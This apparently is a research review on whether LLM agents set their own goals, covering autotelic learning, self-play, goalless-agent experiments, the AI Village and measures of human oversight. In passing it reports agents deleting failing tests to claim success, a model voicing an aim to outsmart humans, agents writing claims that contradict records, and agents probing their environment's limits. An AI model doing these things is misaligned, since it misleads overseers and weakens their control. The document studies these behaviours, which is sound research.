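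Goals that an agent invents under an open instruction count as self-chosen, as with many of the tasks Voyager set itself in Minecraft, but the wording of the instruction can strongly influence which goals the agent chooses. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of language-model agents. In one common set-up, the prompt tells them they have "no set goal" but then mentions exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting, so an agent that starts a fight may simply have taken up the suggestion. The researchers also ran the world without this text, which makes it easier to tell whether such fights result from the prompt.

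An agent most clearly sets its own goal when it pursues one nobody asked for, but such cases are easy to misidentify. An agent that deletes a failing test so that it can report the job as finished is still pursuing its assigned goal, but by a bad method. It has a new goal only if its behaviour makes no sense as a way of doing the job, which is often hard to establish in real incidents.

### Whose goals are they?

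Some people would deny that any of these agents has goals of its own. They would say that any goal an agent produces belongs to the people who chose the model, its training and its prompt, even if the goal surprises them.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) accept much of this in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, although they built an agent that sets its own tasks. They write that the agent's implementation and prompt always constrain its goals, however vague the prompt, and they aim only for an agent that appears to choose. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an autonomous agent gets its norms from what it needs to persist. A bacterium that swims towards sugar would presumably meet this standard. Masumori classes Claude Code and Codex as sophisticated automation because they pursue tasks that people define.

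The usual reply is that the argument confuses the question of who built the process that produces goals with the question of why that process produced one goal rather than another. A programmer who writes a chess program builds the process that picks its moves, but if the program beats the programmer, it would be odd to credit the programmer with the winning move. In the same way, people can design a goal generator without choosing the goals it produces.

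Goals have the same origin in all agents, but what determines an agent's choice of goal varies. Suppose the shop's agent decides to speed up the search page because its notes record several complaints about it. That choice depended on the agent's own experience, and a copy with different notes might have chosen something else. But if the prompt gave "speed up the search page" as an example, the choice came mostly from the prompt.

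The reply doesn't refute Masumori, who asks whether anything is at stake for the agent. Codex doesn't need to fix bugs to survive, and more freedom to choose its tasks wouldn't change that. But every current agent fails Masumori's standard, so it can't help anyone compare them. Asking whether an agent chooses its own tasks is more useful for judging experiments.

Whether an agent chooses its own goals depends on what counts as part of the agent. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of Agent57, a game-playing system. Before each round, a mechanism sets the balance between the game's own rewards and rewards for exploring. Agent57's designers treated this mechanism as separate from the agent, but if it counts as part of the agent, then Agent57 chooses its own goals.

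### Learning by pursuing one's own goals

Autotelic agents existed before language models were good enough to help them. They usually learn by reinforcement learning, and they have four parts. The *goal space* is the set of goals the agent can represent, such as every spot on a table where a robot arm could put a cube. The *goal generator* picks a goal from that space, and the *success test* checks whether the agent achieved it. The *learner* then adjusts the agent's behaviour to make success more likely.

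The survey writes a goal as a pair

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

where $z_g$ describes the goal and $R_g$ is the success test. Both are necessary. "Tidy the table" gives the learner nothing to work with until something can tell a tidy table from an untidy one.

Designers can supply some of these parts by hand. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when people have defined the goal space and the success tests, so an agent that chooses goals from a list qualifies. Their survey found only a handful of systems that learned all the parts, and most could only set goals that resembled outcomes they had already seen.

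### Practising where progress is fastest

An agent with many possible goals can waste most of its time on ones that it has already mastered or can't achieve. A common remedy is to practise the goals on which its success rate is changing fastest. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used this rule for a simulated robot arm that could reach for a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack it on another. *Learning progress* on goal type $i$ is the recent success rate minus an earlier one:

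$$LP_i = C_i^{\text{recent}} - C_i^{\text{earlier}}$$

With $N$ types of goal, the agent picks type $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of practice that it spreads evenly over all the types. The table works through an invented example with three types of goal.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Practice if ε = 0 | Practice if ε = 0.2 |
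|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 9% | 14% |
| Push | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 87% | 76% |
| Reach | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4% | 10% |

Without random practice, the agent spends about 87% of its time (0.20/0.23) on pushing. It spends little time on stacking because it is barely improving at it, and little on reaching because it has almost nothing left to learn there. Random practice lets the agent return to stacking occasionally, in case pushing has taught it something that helps.

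The rule uses the absolute value of progress so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. If its success at reaching fell from 0.98 to 0.78, reaching would get as much practice as pushing. In the experiments, agents that followed the rule coped better with impossible goals, forgetting and changes to the arm's body than agents that picked goals at random.

Choosing goals of medium difficulty would be simpler than choosing them by learning progress, but it works badly when success depends on chance. If a goal depends on a coin toss, the agent will succeed about half the time however much it practises, so the goal will always seem worth practising. An agent that follows learning progress eventually gives up on such a goal, because its progress stays near zero.

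The main difficulty is measuring progress. If the agent in the table had tried pushing 20 times in each period, the rise from 0.30 to 0.50 would mean ten successes instead of six, which could easily be luck. More attempts give a better estimate but leave less time for learning, and testing every goal becomes impractical when there are thousands.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent predict its success rate on each goal from the goal's wording, so practice on one goal also updated its estimates for similar ones. In a text game about objects, plants and animals, this was the only method they tested that mastered the whole set of goals as the set changed. Other methods needed experts to sort the goals into groups first. MAGELLAN's agent still chose from goals that people had supplied.

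Language models don't seem to choose goals this way without such machinery. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Nobody was paid to learn the recipes or told that a test would follow. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept making a potion they had already worked out or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike.

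Repeatedly making a known potion suggests that these models had little tendency to seek out things to learn, though it wasn't an error, since the players were free to choose. Asking the models to reason first, or to answer as a student would, helped only a little. The five models, which included GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, are now old, but the newer GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played the original on-screen version.

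### LMA3: a language model proposes and scores the goals

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to supply the goal space, the goal generator and the success test. Their agent, LMA3, acted in a text-based simulated kitchen, where it could move, cut and cook ingredients for 25 steps at a time.

LMA3 began with random actions. After each attempt, ChatGPT read the log and listed up to ten things the agent had achieved, whether or not it had been trying to. These descriptions became goals for later attempts, and the agent stored the shortest sequence of actions that had achieved each one. After 4,000 attempts, ChatGPT also began to propose harder goals and break each into two to four goals the agent had already achieved. ChatGPT also judged whether the agent had achieved each goal.

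In 10,000 attempts, the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, such as "waste food" and "cook two red ingredients". There were fewer distinct goals than that, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count separately. Nearly all the harder goals that ChatGPT proposed were recipes, which the researchers attributed to the narrow setting.

The researchers also wrote 69 goals that a person might care about in this kitchen, such as slicing a potato, and didn't show them to the agent. They searched the agent's stored action sequences, using a test that always judged success correctly, and found ones that achieved 98% of these goals, though the agent had not always described correctly what it had done.

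ChatGPT's judgements were less reliable. In a check of 100 attempts, it counted 9% of the failures as successes and 9% of the successes as failures. Such errors matter most for hard goals. If an agent tries a goal 100 times and succeeds ten times, a judge with these error rates will accept about nine of the successes and eight of the failures. Nearly half of the recorded successes would be false, and LMA3 could replace a working sequence in its memory with a false one that was shorter.

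The kitchen was also the same every time, so the agent could succeed by replaying stored actions. LMA3 showed that a language model could supply a wide range of goals that people recognise, but its results were weak evidence of general skill.

### Models that write their own practice problems

In self-play, one model writes problems and another solves them, or a single model does both. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to do both on programming tasks. The model wrote a short program with an input, and software ran it to find the correct output. The model then had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or work out the program from examples.

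If the solver's average success rate on a task was $\bar r$, the proposer earned

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A task earned a reward of 0.75 if the solver got it right in two of eight tries, and nothing if the solver always or never got it right. This rewards difficulty rather than learning progress, so a task with a random answer could earn a high reward even though the solver could learn nothing from it. The researchers prevented this by rejecting programs that gave different outputs when run twice.

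Training started from one trivial program that returned its input. Average scores on standard tests of coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6. "Zero data" refers only to this stage, since the original models had already learned from a vast amount of human text. People also chose the kinds of task and the reward.

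Learning to write better problems contributed little. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver role raised it to 45.4, four-fifths of that gain.

One Llama-based model also wrote of an aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. The example shows that a model can produce worrying reasoning even when its practice tasks are harmless, but it isn't evidence that the model had adopted the aim.

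### Why self-play stalls

Other systems soon followed. In a July 2026 survey of self-improvement, Wen describes R-Zero, which trains a problem-writer and a separate solver, and Agent0, which extends the method to agents that use tools. Such systems could in principle improve forever, because the problems get harder as the solver gets better, but their progress often levels off or reverses.

The new problems an agent sets itself may differ only on the surface. For example, a hundred puzzles about trains, apples and wages could all require the same subtraction. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play systems can vary the wording of problems while repeatedly testing the same skill, and that they can return in later rounds to kinds of problem they had dropped.

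Some systems have no correct answers to check against, so they reward the solver for giving the same answer consistently. A solver that always wrongly calls 1900 a leap year would get full marks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that strictly filtering which problems entered training kept training stable with every reward they tried, including this one. Without the filter, no reward prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for consistency, giving the problem-writer access to correct answers made collapse faster, because the cleaner problems made it easier for the solver to learn to agree with itself.

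Correct grading doesn't guarantee useful problems either. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which software can check every proof. For each statement the model hadn't yet proved, a problem-writer proposed an easier, related one. When the problem-writer was rewarded only for suitable difficulty, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original statements. The solver could prove many of these new statements but learned little that helped it prove the remaining original ones.

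The researchers added a guide, a copy of the original model that scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. With the guide, the new problems stayed close in style to the original statements. Based on curves fitted to the results, the system should eventually prove 67.1% of the statements with the guide, compared with 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gain is small, given that the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The projected share was 7% higher for the full method than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the original statements.

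After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter version proved in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and trained on its successes. The proofs are genuine, but the result doesn't show that the small model would do better on other mathematics.

In a variant where the problem-writer never learned, the solver gradually ran out of useful problems, so training the problem-writer may matter more in long runs than it did in Absolute Zero. In another variant, the problem-writer didn't see the unproved statements, and self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The practice problems helped only when they led towards targets that people had chosen, so they were much like steps towards an assigned aim.

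*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a more general reason for the stalls. A model that trains only on its own output gets no new information, so once it has learned what it can from that output, further training mostly reinforces what it already does. A proof checker or the result of running a program adds outside information, but not about which problems are worth solving.

### A general agent that assigns itself tasks

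Nachkov and colleagues tested whether an ordinary language-model agent could choose its own goals. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights stayed fixed, and let it run code and list, read and write files. At the start of each run, the agent read any message from a user and proposed a task, which could follow, change or replace the message. If there was no message, it had to come up with its own task. It then did the task and wrote a summary to a file that it could consult in later runs. Its prompt encouraged it to be curious and explore.

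The agent did well at the tasks it set itself but chose them poorly. When left to choose, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, a prime number checker, a leap-year checker and several checkers for perfect squares. These are standard exercises for beginners, and the researchers think the model chose them because they are common in its training data. The agent explored its files only when the prompt told it to, and even then it often reread the same ones.

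*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) similarly argues that current agents in general explore by producing random variations, whereas open-ended curiosity requires an agent to come up with the question it investigates. The list of beginners' exercises fits this description of current agents well. Nobody told the agent to write a palindrome checker, so it counts as a self-chosen goal, but nothing the agent had found in its surroundings gave it a reason to write one.

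Poor memory made the agent's choices worse. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without describing the task, and then set itself the same task in the next run. When Nachkov and colleagues told it to save the task, its actions and the outcome together, its choices became more varied. The agent also followed a user's request for newer kinds of task, but only for one run, because it didn't save the request.

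The agent could find and explain the program that ran it when a question described that program as someone else's, but it failed to connect questions about itself with that program. Such an agent would struggle to set a goal such as fixing a weakness in its own memory.

The study is observational, with no control runs or counts, so it can't show how often each failure occurred. The researchers point out that developers train models to solve tasks, not to choose them. They suggest training models to manage memory and pick tasks that build on one another. Model size probably matters too, since Qwen3-4B was small even in 2025. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, better-organised memory files and a similar prompt to be curious, and saw a far wider range of activities.

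## What agents do when nobody gives them a goal

Nachkov and Cloos encouraged their agents to be curious. Other researchers have given agents as little direction as possible. A model needs some text to respond to, so in practice "no goal" means a short instruction such as "Do what you want." The agent's behavior then depends on the model, the rest of the prompt, the files it can access and who answers its messages.

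### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the harness started the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. The agent could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply to the agent. It could not run code or browse the web.

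Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
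| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

In one project, o3 read about route-finding methods inspired by ants, which mark good paths with a scent. It designed a version with a second, repellent scent for bad paths and wrote a program to test it. Since it couldn't run the program, it reasoned through it step by step and found four bugs. In one experiment, Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own memory instead, then redesigned the experiment to predict only the type of action.

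The differences between models are probably real. By a rough calculation, if the model made no difference, three or more of the six would have shown the same pattern in all three runs only about 3% of the time. Szeider used settings that make a model's output less random, which would also make repeated runs more alike. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had its randomness set to zero and still produced all three patterns. The exact count of 7, 4 and 7 is less certain. Grok's "project" was a simulation of emotions with philosophical undertones, which another reader might have classified differently.

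### What the prompt and the operator contributed

The prompt encouraged this behaviour, though Szeider calls it unprompted. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", stated that it "must proactively choose what to explore" and ended with "Enjoy!" An agent following these instructions had to find something to explore, so the study can't show whether it would have started anything without them.

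The prompt also described the agent as existing in cycles, having lasting memories and writing private notes to itself. There were no files or programs to examine, so the agent's own situation was one of the few concrete things it had to write about. That may be why 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent itself. The prompt doesn't explain the differences between models, since GPT-5 and o3 built things with the same prompt.

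The operator's replies influenced some runs too. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The agent chose "emergence" as its first topic, and the operator approved its definition and supplied examples. An Opus agent was exploring a link between its own nature and Gödel's theorems in logic, but turned to scientific theories after the operator challenged it. Later it asked how their interaction could be won. The operator answered that the game couldn't be infinite "since I'm mortal", and the agent spent its last cycles on how an ending gives things meaning.

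Sonnet, Opus and Gemini averaged about seven messages to the operator per run, and all nine of their runs were about the agent itself. The other three models averaged fewer than two, and they spent seven of their nine runs on projects. Conversation may have drawn agents towards philosophy, or philosophical agents may have had more to ask. Repeating the runs with an operator who always gives the same neutral reply could separate these explanations.

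No agent asked for more abilities, which is mildly informative because an agent could have asked the operator. No agent tried to keep running after its session ended either, but that is less informative because memory and messages gave it no obvious way to try.

### The same project every time

*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes an informal test with more powerful tools. Each agent had a clean computer, was told to decide for itself what to do, and worked for 42 rounds. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Codex built a to-do app. Ou restarted the test on a fresh machine several times, without reporting how many, and each agent returned to its original theme, although Claude sometimes switched programming language.

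Ou suggests that a model on an empty machine can draw only on its training. The to-do app fits this explanation well, since such apps are a standard exercise in programming tutorials, as are the calculators and palindrome checkers that Nachkov and colleagues got from a much smaller model.

Ou told one Claude agent to spend about 80% of its effort improving what it had and 20% exploring. That agent gave its simulation increasing mathematical depth, while an agent without the guideline kept adding shallow features. This is a single comparison, but the guideline affected what the agent pursued without naming a goal.

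### Offices full of unfinished work

An agent in a real workplace has plenty to respond to. For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four sets of public-service files: a city's budget round, a hospital's ward plan, a college's course catalogue and a river-monitoring programme. Each contained real problems for the agent to find, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data, and the researchers could check any solution against the records. The files changed only if the agent changed them.

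Ten models worked in these files across 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. Three of the four prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

Under the open prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half, so many agents summarized files they hadn't opened. Across all runs, agents reread files in 27.3% of turns.

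The researchers also classified the open-prompt runs by the files they left behind:

| How the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No file, and the agent kept going until it ran out of turns or time | 80.3% |
| No file, and the agent read the records and stopped | 2.7% |
| Only filler, such as a "hello world" file | 6.3% |
| A file that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| A file that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

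The 18.7% figure is a rough measure of how often agents set themselves something to do, partly because it includes filler. Apertus-8B produced something in 90.0% of its open-prompt runs, but in more than half of them it wrote only filler. The measure also misses some real work, because each turn gets only one label and an agent can write a file in a turn labelled as something else. Claude Sonnet 4's production rate was 32.2%, yet about half of its runs ended with a file that made claims about the records.

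Doing nothing may also have been a sensible response. In 32.4% of the open-prompt runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but the harness gave it no way to ask for one. A new employee told "You have no assigned task" might also read the files and wait. One university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. It picked Mistral-Small, one of the least productive models, because the model wrote no filler and nothing that contradicted the records.

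### An empty folder, and a newer model

In an earlier study, *Do What You Want*, Kozachek ran the same ten models 1,000 times in a nearly empty folder. Kozachek and Srivastava reanalysed those runs with the same rules and found that agents produced something in 16.0% of the open-prompt runs. The difference between this and the 18.7% among the records could be chance. Individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% in the empty folder to 32.2% among the records, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 18.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. Agents also tested the limits of their environment less often when they had records to read, in 0.34 turns per run instead of 0.87. In most of these turns, they were reasoning about blocked software rather than trying to escape.

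The wording of the prompt also affected the rates. In the college files, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under "Do what you want". Two paraphrases of that prompt, with ten runs each, gave 0% and 100%. The typical content of each model's output varied less. Under every wording, Llama wrote filler when it wrote anything, and Qwen's files were consistent with the records.

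Most of the ten models were small or old, and a newer one worked on the planted problems far more often. In a further 600 runs, the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the original models worked on one of the planted problems in 3.1% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4, did so in 87%. It ended 47% of its runs with a file that agreed with the records and 35% with one that contradicted them.

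Sonnet 4.5 may not have needed to be told to look for work. When it was given the city's budget files and only the instruction "Do what you want", it left a file with claims about the records in 13 of 15 runs, and six of those files contradicted the records. "Read and ignore" is therefore a poor description of this model. However, it ran in Claude Code, while the other models used simpler software, so the difference in behavior may not be due entirely to the model.

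### Choosing what to learn

An open prompt makes it hard to compare choices, because one agent may write an essay and another a program. The potion game in which Molinaro and colleagues compared people with language models avoids this by offering only six goals. They measured the variety of a player's choices by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of turns the player spent on potion $i$. A player who makes only one potion scores 0, and one who divides the turns equally among all six scores $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives the number of equally used potions that would produce the same score. People averaged 1.67, equivalent to about 5.3 potions, and GPT-5 averaged 0.12, equivalent to about 1.1.

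| Player | Variety (entropy) | Chose the same potion as last turn | Correct recipes while choosing freely | Correct recipes in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

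GPT-5 appeared far better than people before the test, but its median test score was 17%, which is what a player who knows one recipe out of six would get. It had usually found one recipe and repeated it. Gemini explored nearly as widely as people did and learned almost everything, so language models don't inevitably explore narrowly. Centaur, which its developers trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people but learned very little.

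In each of its 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, though its recipes were right only about as often as guesses. When Molinaro and colleagues recast the potions as acrobatic moves, Claude's accuracy rose to 45%, but it still nearly always practised the first move on the list. This looks more like a bias toward the first option than a preference for a particular goal.

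In the on-screen version, GPT-5.4 also stayed with one potion on most turns and tended to repeat the same recipe even when the recipe was wrong. Its variety score was 0.30, and it got 18% of the test right. But it was told to complete the task on the web page, so it may have been trying to get through the turns rather than to learn.

In a second game, players filled a net with crabs, octopuses or fish and lost their progress if they switched animals. People stuck with their first choice for longer than was wise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck with its first choice much longer than people did, abandoning it in only 10 of 40 runs, while Gemini behaved much like people. Players earned a point for each full net, so this game tests commitment to a choice more than goal-setting.

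### Free weeks in the AI Village

The longest-running observations of agents choosing their own goals come from the AI Village, a public project in which agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat. It began in April 2025 with four agents and now has 27, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Staff normally assign a goal, but every few weeks they let the agents choose their own. Each agent updates its memory file after every 40 actions and rereads it at the start of its next session, so its choices can build on months of notes.

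Staff wrote the messages that open each free week, and these messages are the most reliable evidence of what information the agents had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the accounts of what happened next, and each account carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.

The opening messages restricted the agents' choices more than the phrase "choose your own goal" suggests. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a staff member asked the agents not to make documents or spreadsheets and not to report supposed bugs, because they had been doing both a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made animated art, o3 tried to build a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived research papers. Claude Opus 4.1 compared online courses and then, despite the request, wrote a document on AI ethics.

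In December, the agents in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) received an opening message with a request for something entirely new and a suggestion to clear their inboxes as a side project. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made clearing the inboxes their main project. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of activity in the Village. Two Gemini agents compiled an elaborate catalogue of computer faults until a staff member explained that most of the faults were the agents' own misclicks.

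The message in February 2026 urged agents to keep working and "not to sleep, wait, or monitor", and announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Village's longest-serving agent, would retire that week. Many of the projects in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) were about the Village's past, including an archive, a timeline of 487 events and tributes to the departing agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reportedly wrote 52 essays, mostly on how agents work together. The retirement news and the agents' memory files, which are full of Village history, may have prompted some of this work.

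Agents also chose activities related to their earlier assignments. In the third week of August 2025, their goal was to finish as many online games as possible. In the free week that followed, Claude Opus 4 played the number game 2048 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved sudoku puzzles, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*. After a park clean-up in February, one agent worked on a toolkit for organising clean-ups as its free project.

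The AI Village team warns in its review of 2025 that it runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so it can't separate a model's tendencies from that copy's history. The agents also read one another's messages. When the team repeated the games week without the group chat, agents stayed with whichever game they tried first, much as most models did with potions. The Village shows that an agent can choose a project and work on it for days, but not how often a model would do so without suggestions, memories and other agents.

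### Acting when the task is meaningless

An agent's surroundings can prompt it to act even when it has no description of its task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of simulated chores, science experiments and shopping trips. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else in place, including the agent's earlier actions. The model could either act or ask the user a question. The table shows how often three of the five models acted.

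| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |

Unlike Kozachek and Srivastava's agents, these agents could ask for instructions. They usually carried on without asking, but GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek asked about the task more than half the time in the science experiments.

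Whether the agent acted depended heavily on what it had just done. GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when a chore had an obvious next step, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination. For example, if it had picked up an object and reached a cupboard, the obvious next step was to open the cupboard or put the object away.

Some models wrote that the task was missing and then acted as if they knew it. Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page selling curtains, where it had already selected grey. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that it wouldn't have selected grey unless the task required it, and bought the curtains. In the shopping tasks, DeepSeek acknowledged the missing information in 920 of the 960 responses in which it acted. GPT-5.4 labelled all 920 actions as dependent on details DeepSeek didn't have.

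Liu and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this. A model that learns from recorded tasks can often predict the next step from the previous ones without using the instructions. The researchers fine-tuned several models on such records, then changed the task at a point where the recorded action no longer made sense. In most settings, the models took the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated its new task, to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

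The researchers also tried a training method that penalises a model if its responses depend less on the task than they did before training. Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task was 47.6% with this method, compared with 42.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, so at least part of the problem seems fixable.

### Is acting without a goal choosing one?

The agent that bought the curtains was guessing what a user wanted, using its own earlier click as evidence, so the purchase doesn't count as a self-chosen goal. Opening a cupboard because it is the obvious next step doesn't count either, unless the agent is opening it for some purpose.

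Even if behaviour is all anyone can observe, a single action doesn't show that an agent has a goal such as wanting grey curtains, because the same action fits many goals and also fits having none. A better test is to block the agent's way. Suppose the agent at the online shop receives a blank request and tries to edit the date code, but the file is locked. If the agent looks for another way to correct the dates, it has a goal. If it edits whichever file is open next, it was probably just continuing to edit without a goal.

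By this test, o3's work on ants is a good candidate. It kept the same aim through most of its run, and when it couldn't run its program, it found another way to check the code. GPT-5.4 does poorly because it repeated a recipe that had just failed, which wouldn't help it make the potion.

In one of the strongest examples, o3 spent the AI Village's games week searching its browser history for a spreadsheet, according to AI Digest. It continued in the free week that followed. When scrolling through the history didn't work, it queried the browser's database, then emailed the help desk. Staff replied that the spreadsheet had never existed, and o3 began reconstructing it with the other agents. Nobody had asked o3 to do this, and in the first week it conflicted with the assigned goal. The search may have lasted so long only because o3's memory file kept listing it as unfinished. Rerunning the week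 without that entry would show whether o3 would start the search again.

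## How agents behave with little human oversight

Agents at work usually have a goal that someone has given them, and for much of the time nobody may be watching them pursue it. This differs from the AI Village's free weeks, when the agents had no assignment and plenty of observers.

### What limited oversight can mean

The developers at the online shop could loosen their control of an agent in several ways. They could check on it less often, for example by starting a job on Friday evening and looking at the result on Monday. They could let it choose how to do the job, with permission to run any command and use any system it can reach. Or they could stop reviewing what it learns, and put its notes, tools and retrained weights into use without reading or testing them.

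An agent can have one of these freedoms without the others. For example, a developer may approve every command an agent runs but never read its notes. An agent that works alone all weekend on a sealed computer goes a long time between checks but has little freedom to act. A long gap between checks mainly gives mistakes time to grow, while a bad lesson in the notes that nobody reviews can cause trouble months later, even in a job that someone is watching closely.

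*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if it decides when to change itself and what to change, without a person approving each step. Voyager and ExpeL both qualify.

### How long agents work between interventions

Developers hold most of the data on how agents behave with little human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

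How long an agent runs is a rough measure of its independence, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. The number of times people intervene is a more direct measure. Among Anthropic's staff, that number fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs, where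 more goes wrong.

On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The sample is small, and the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it.

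More recent figures from OpenAI measure how often agents finish without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Human time needed | Finished without intervention, March 2026 | Finished without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
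| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the agent ran. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

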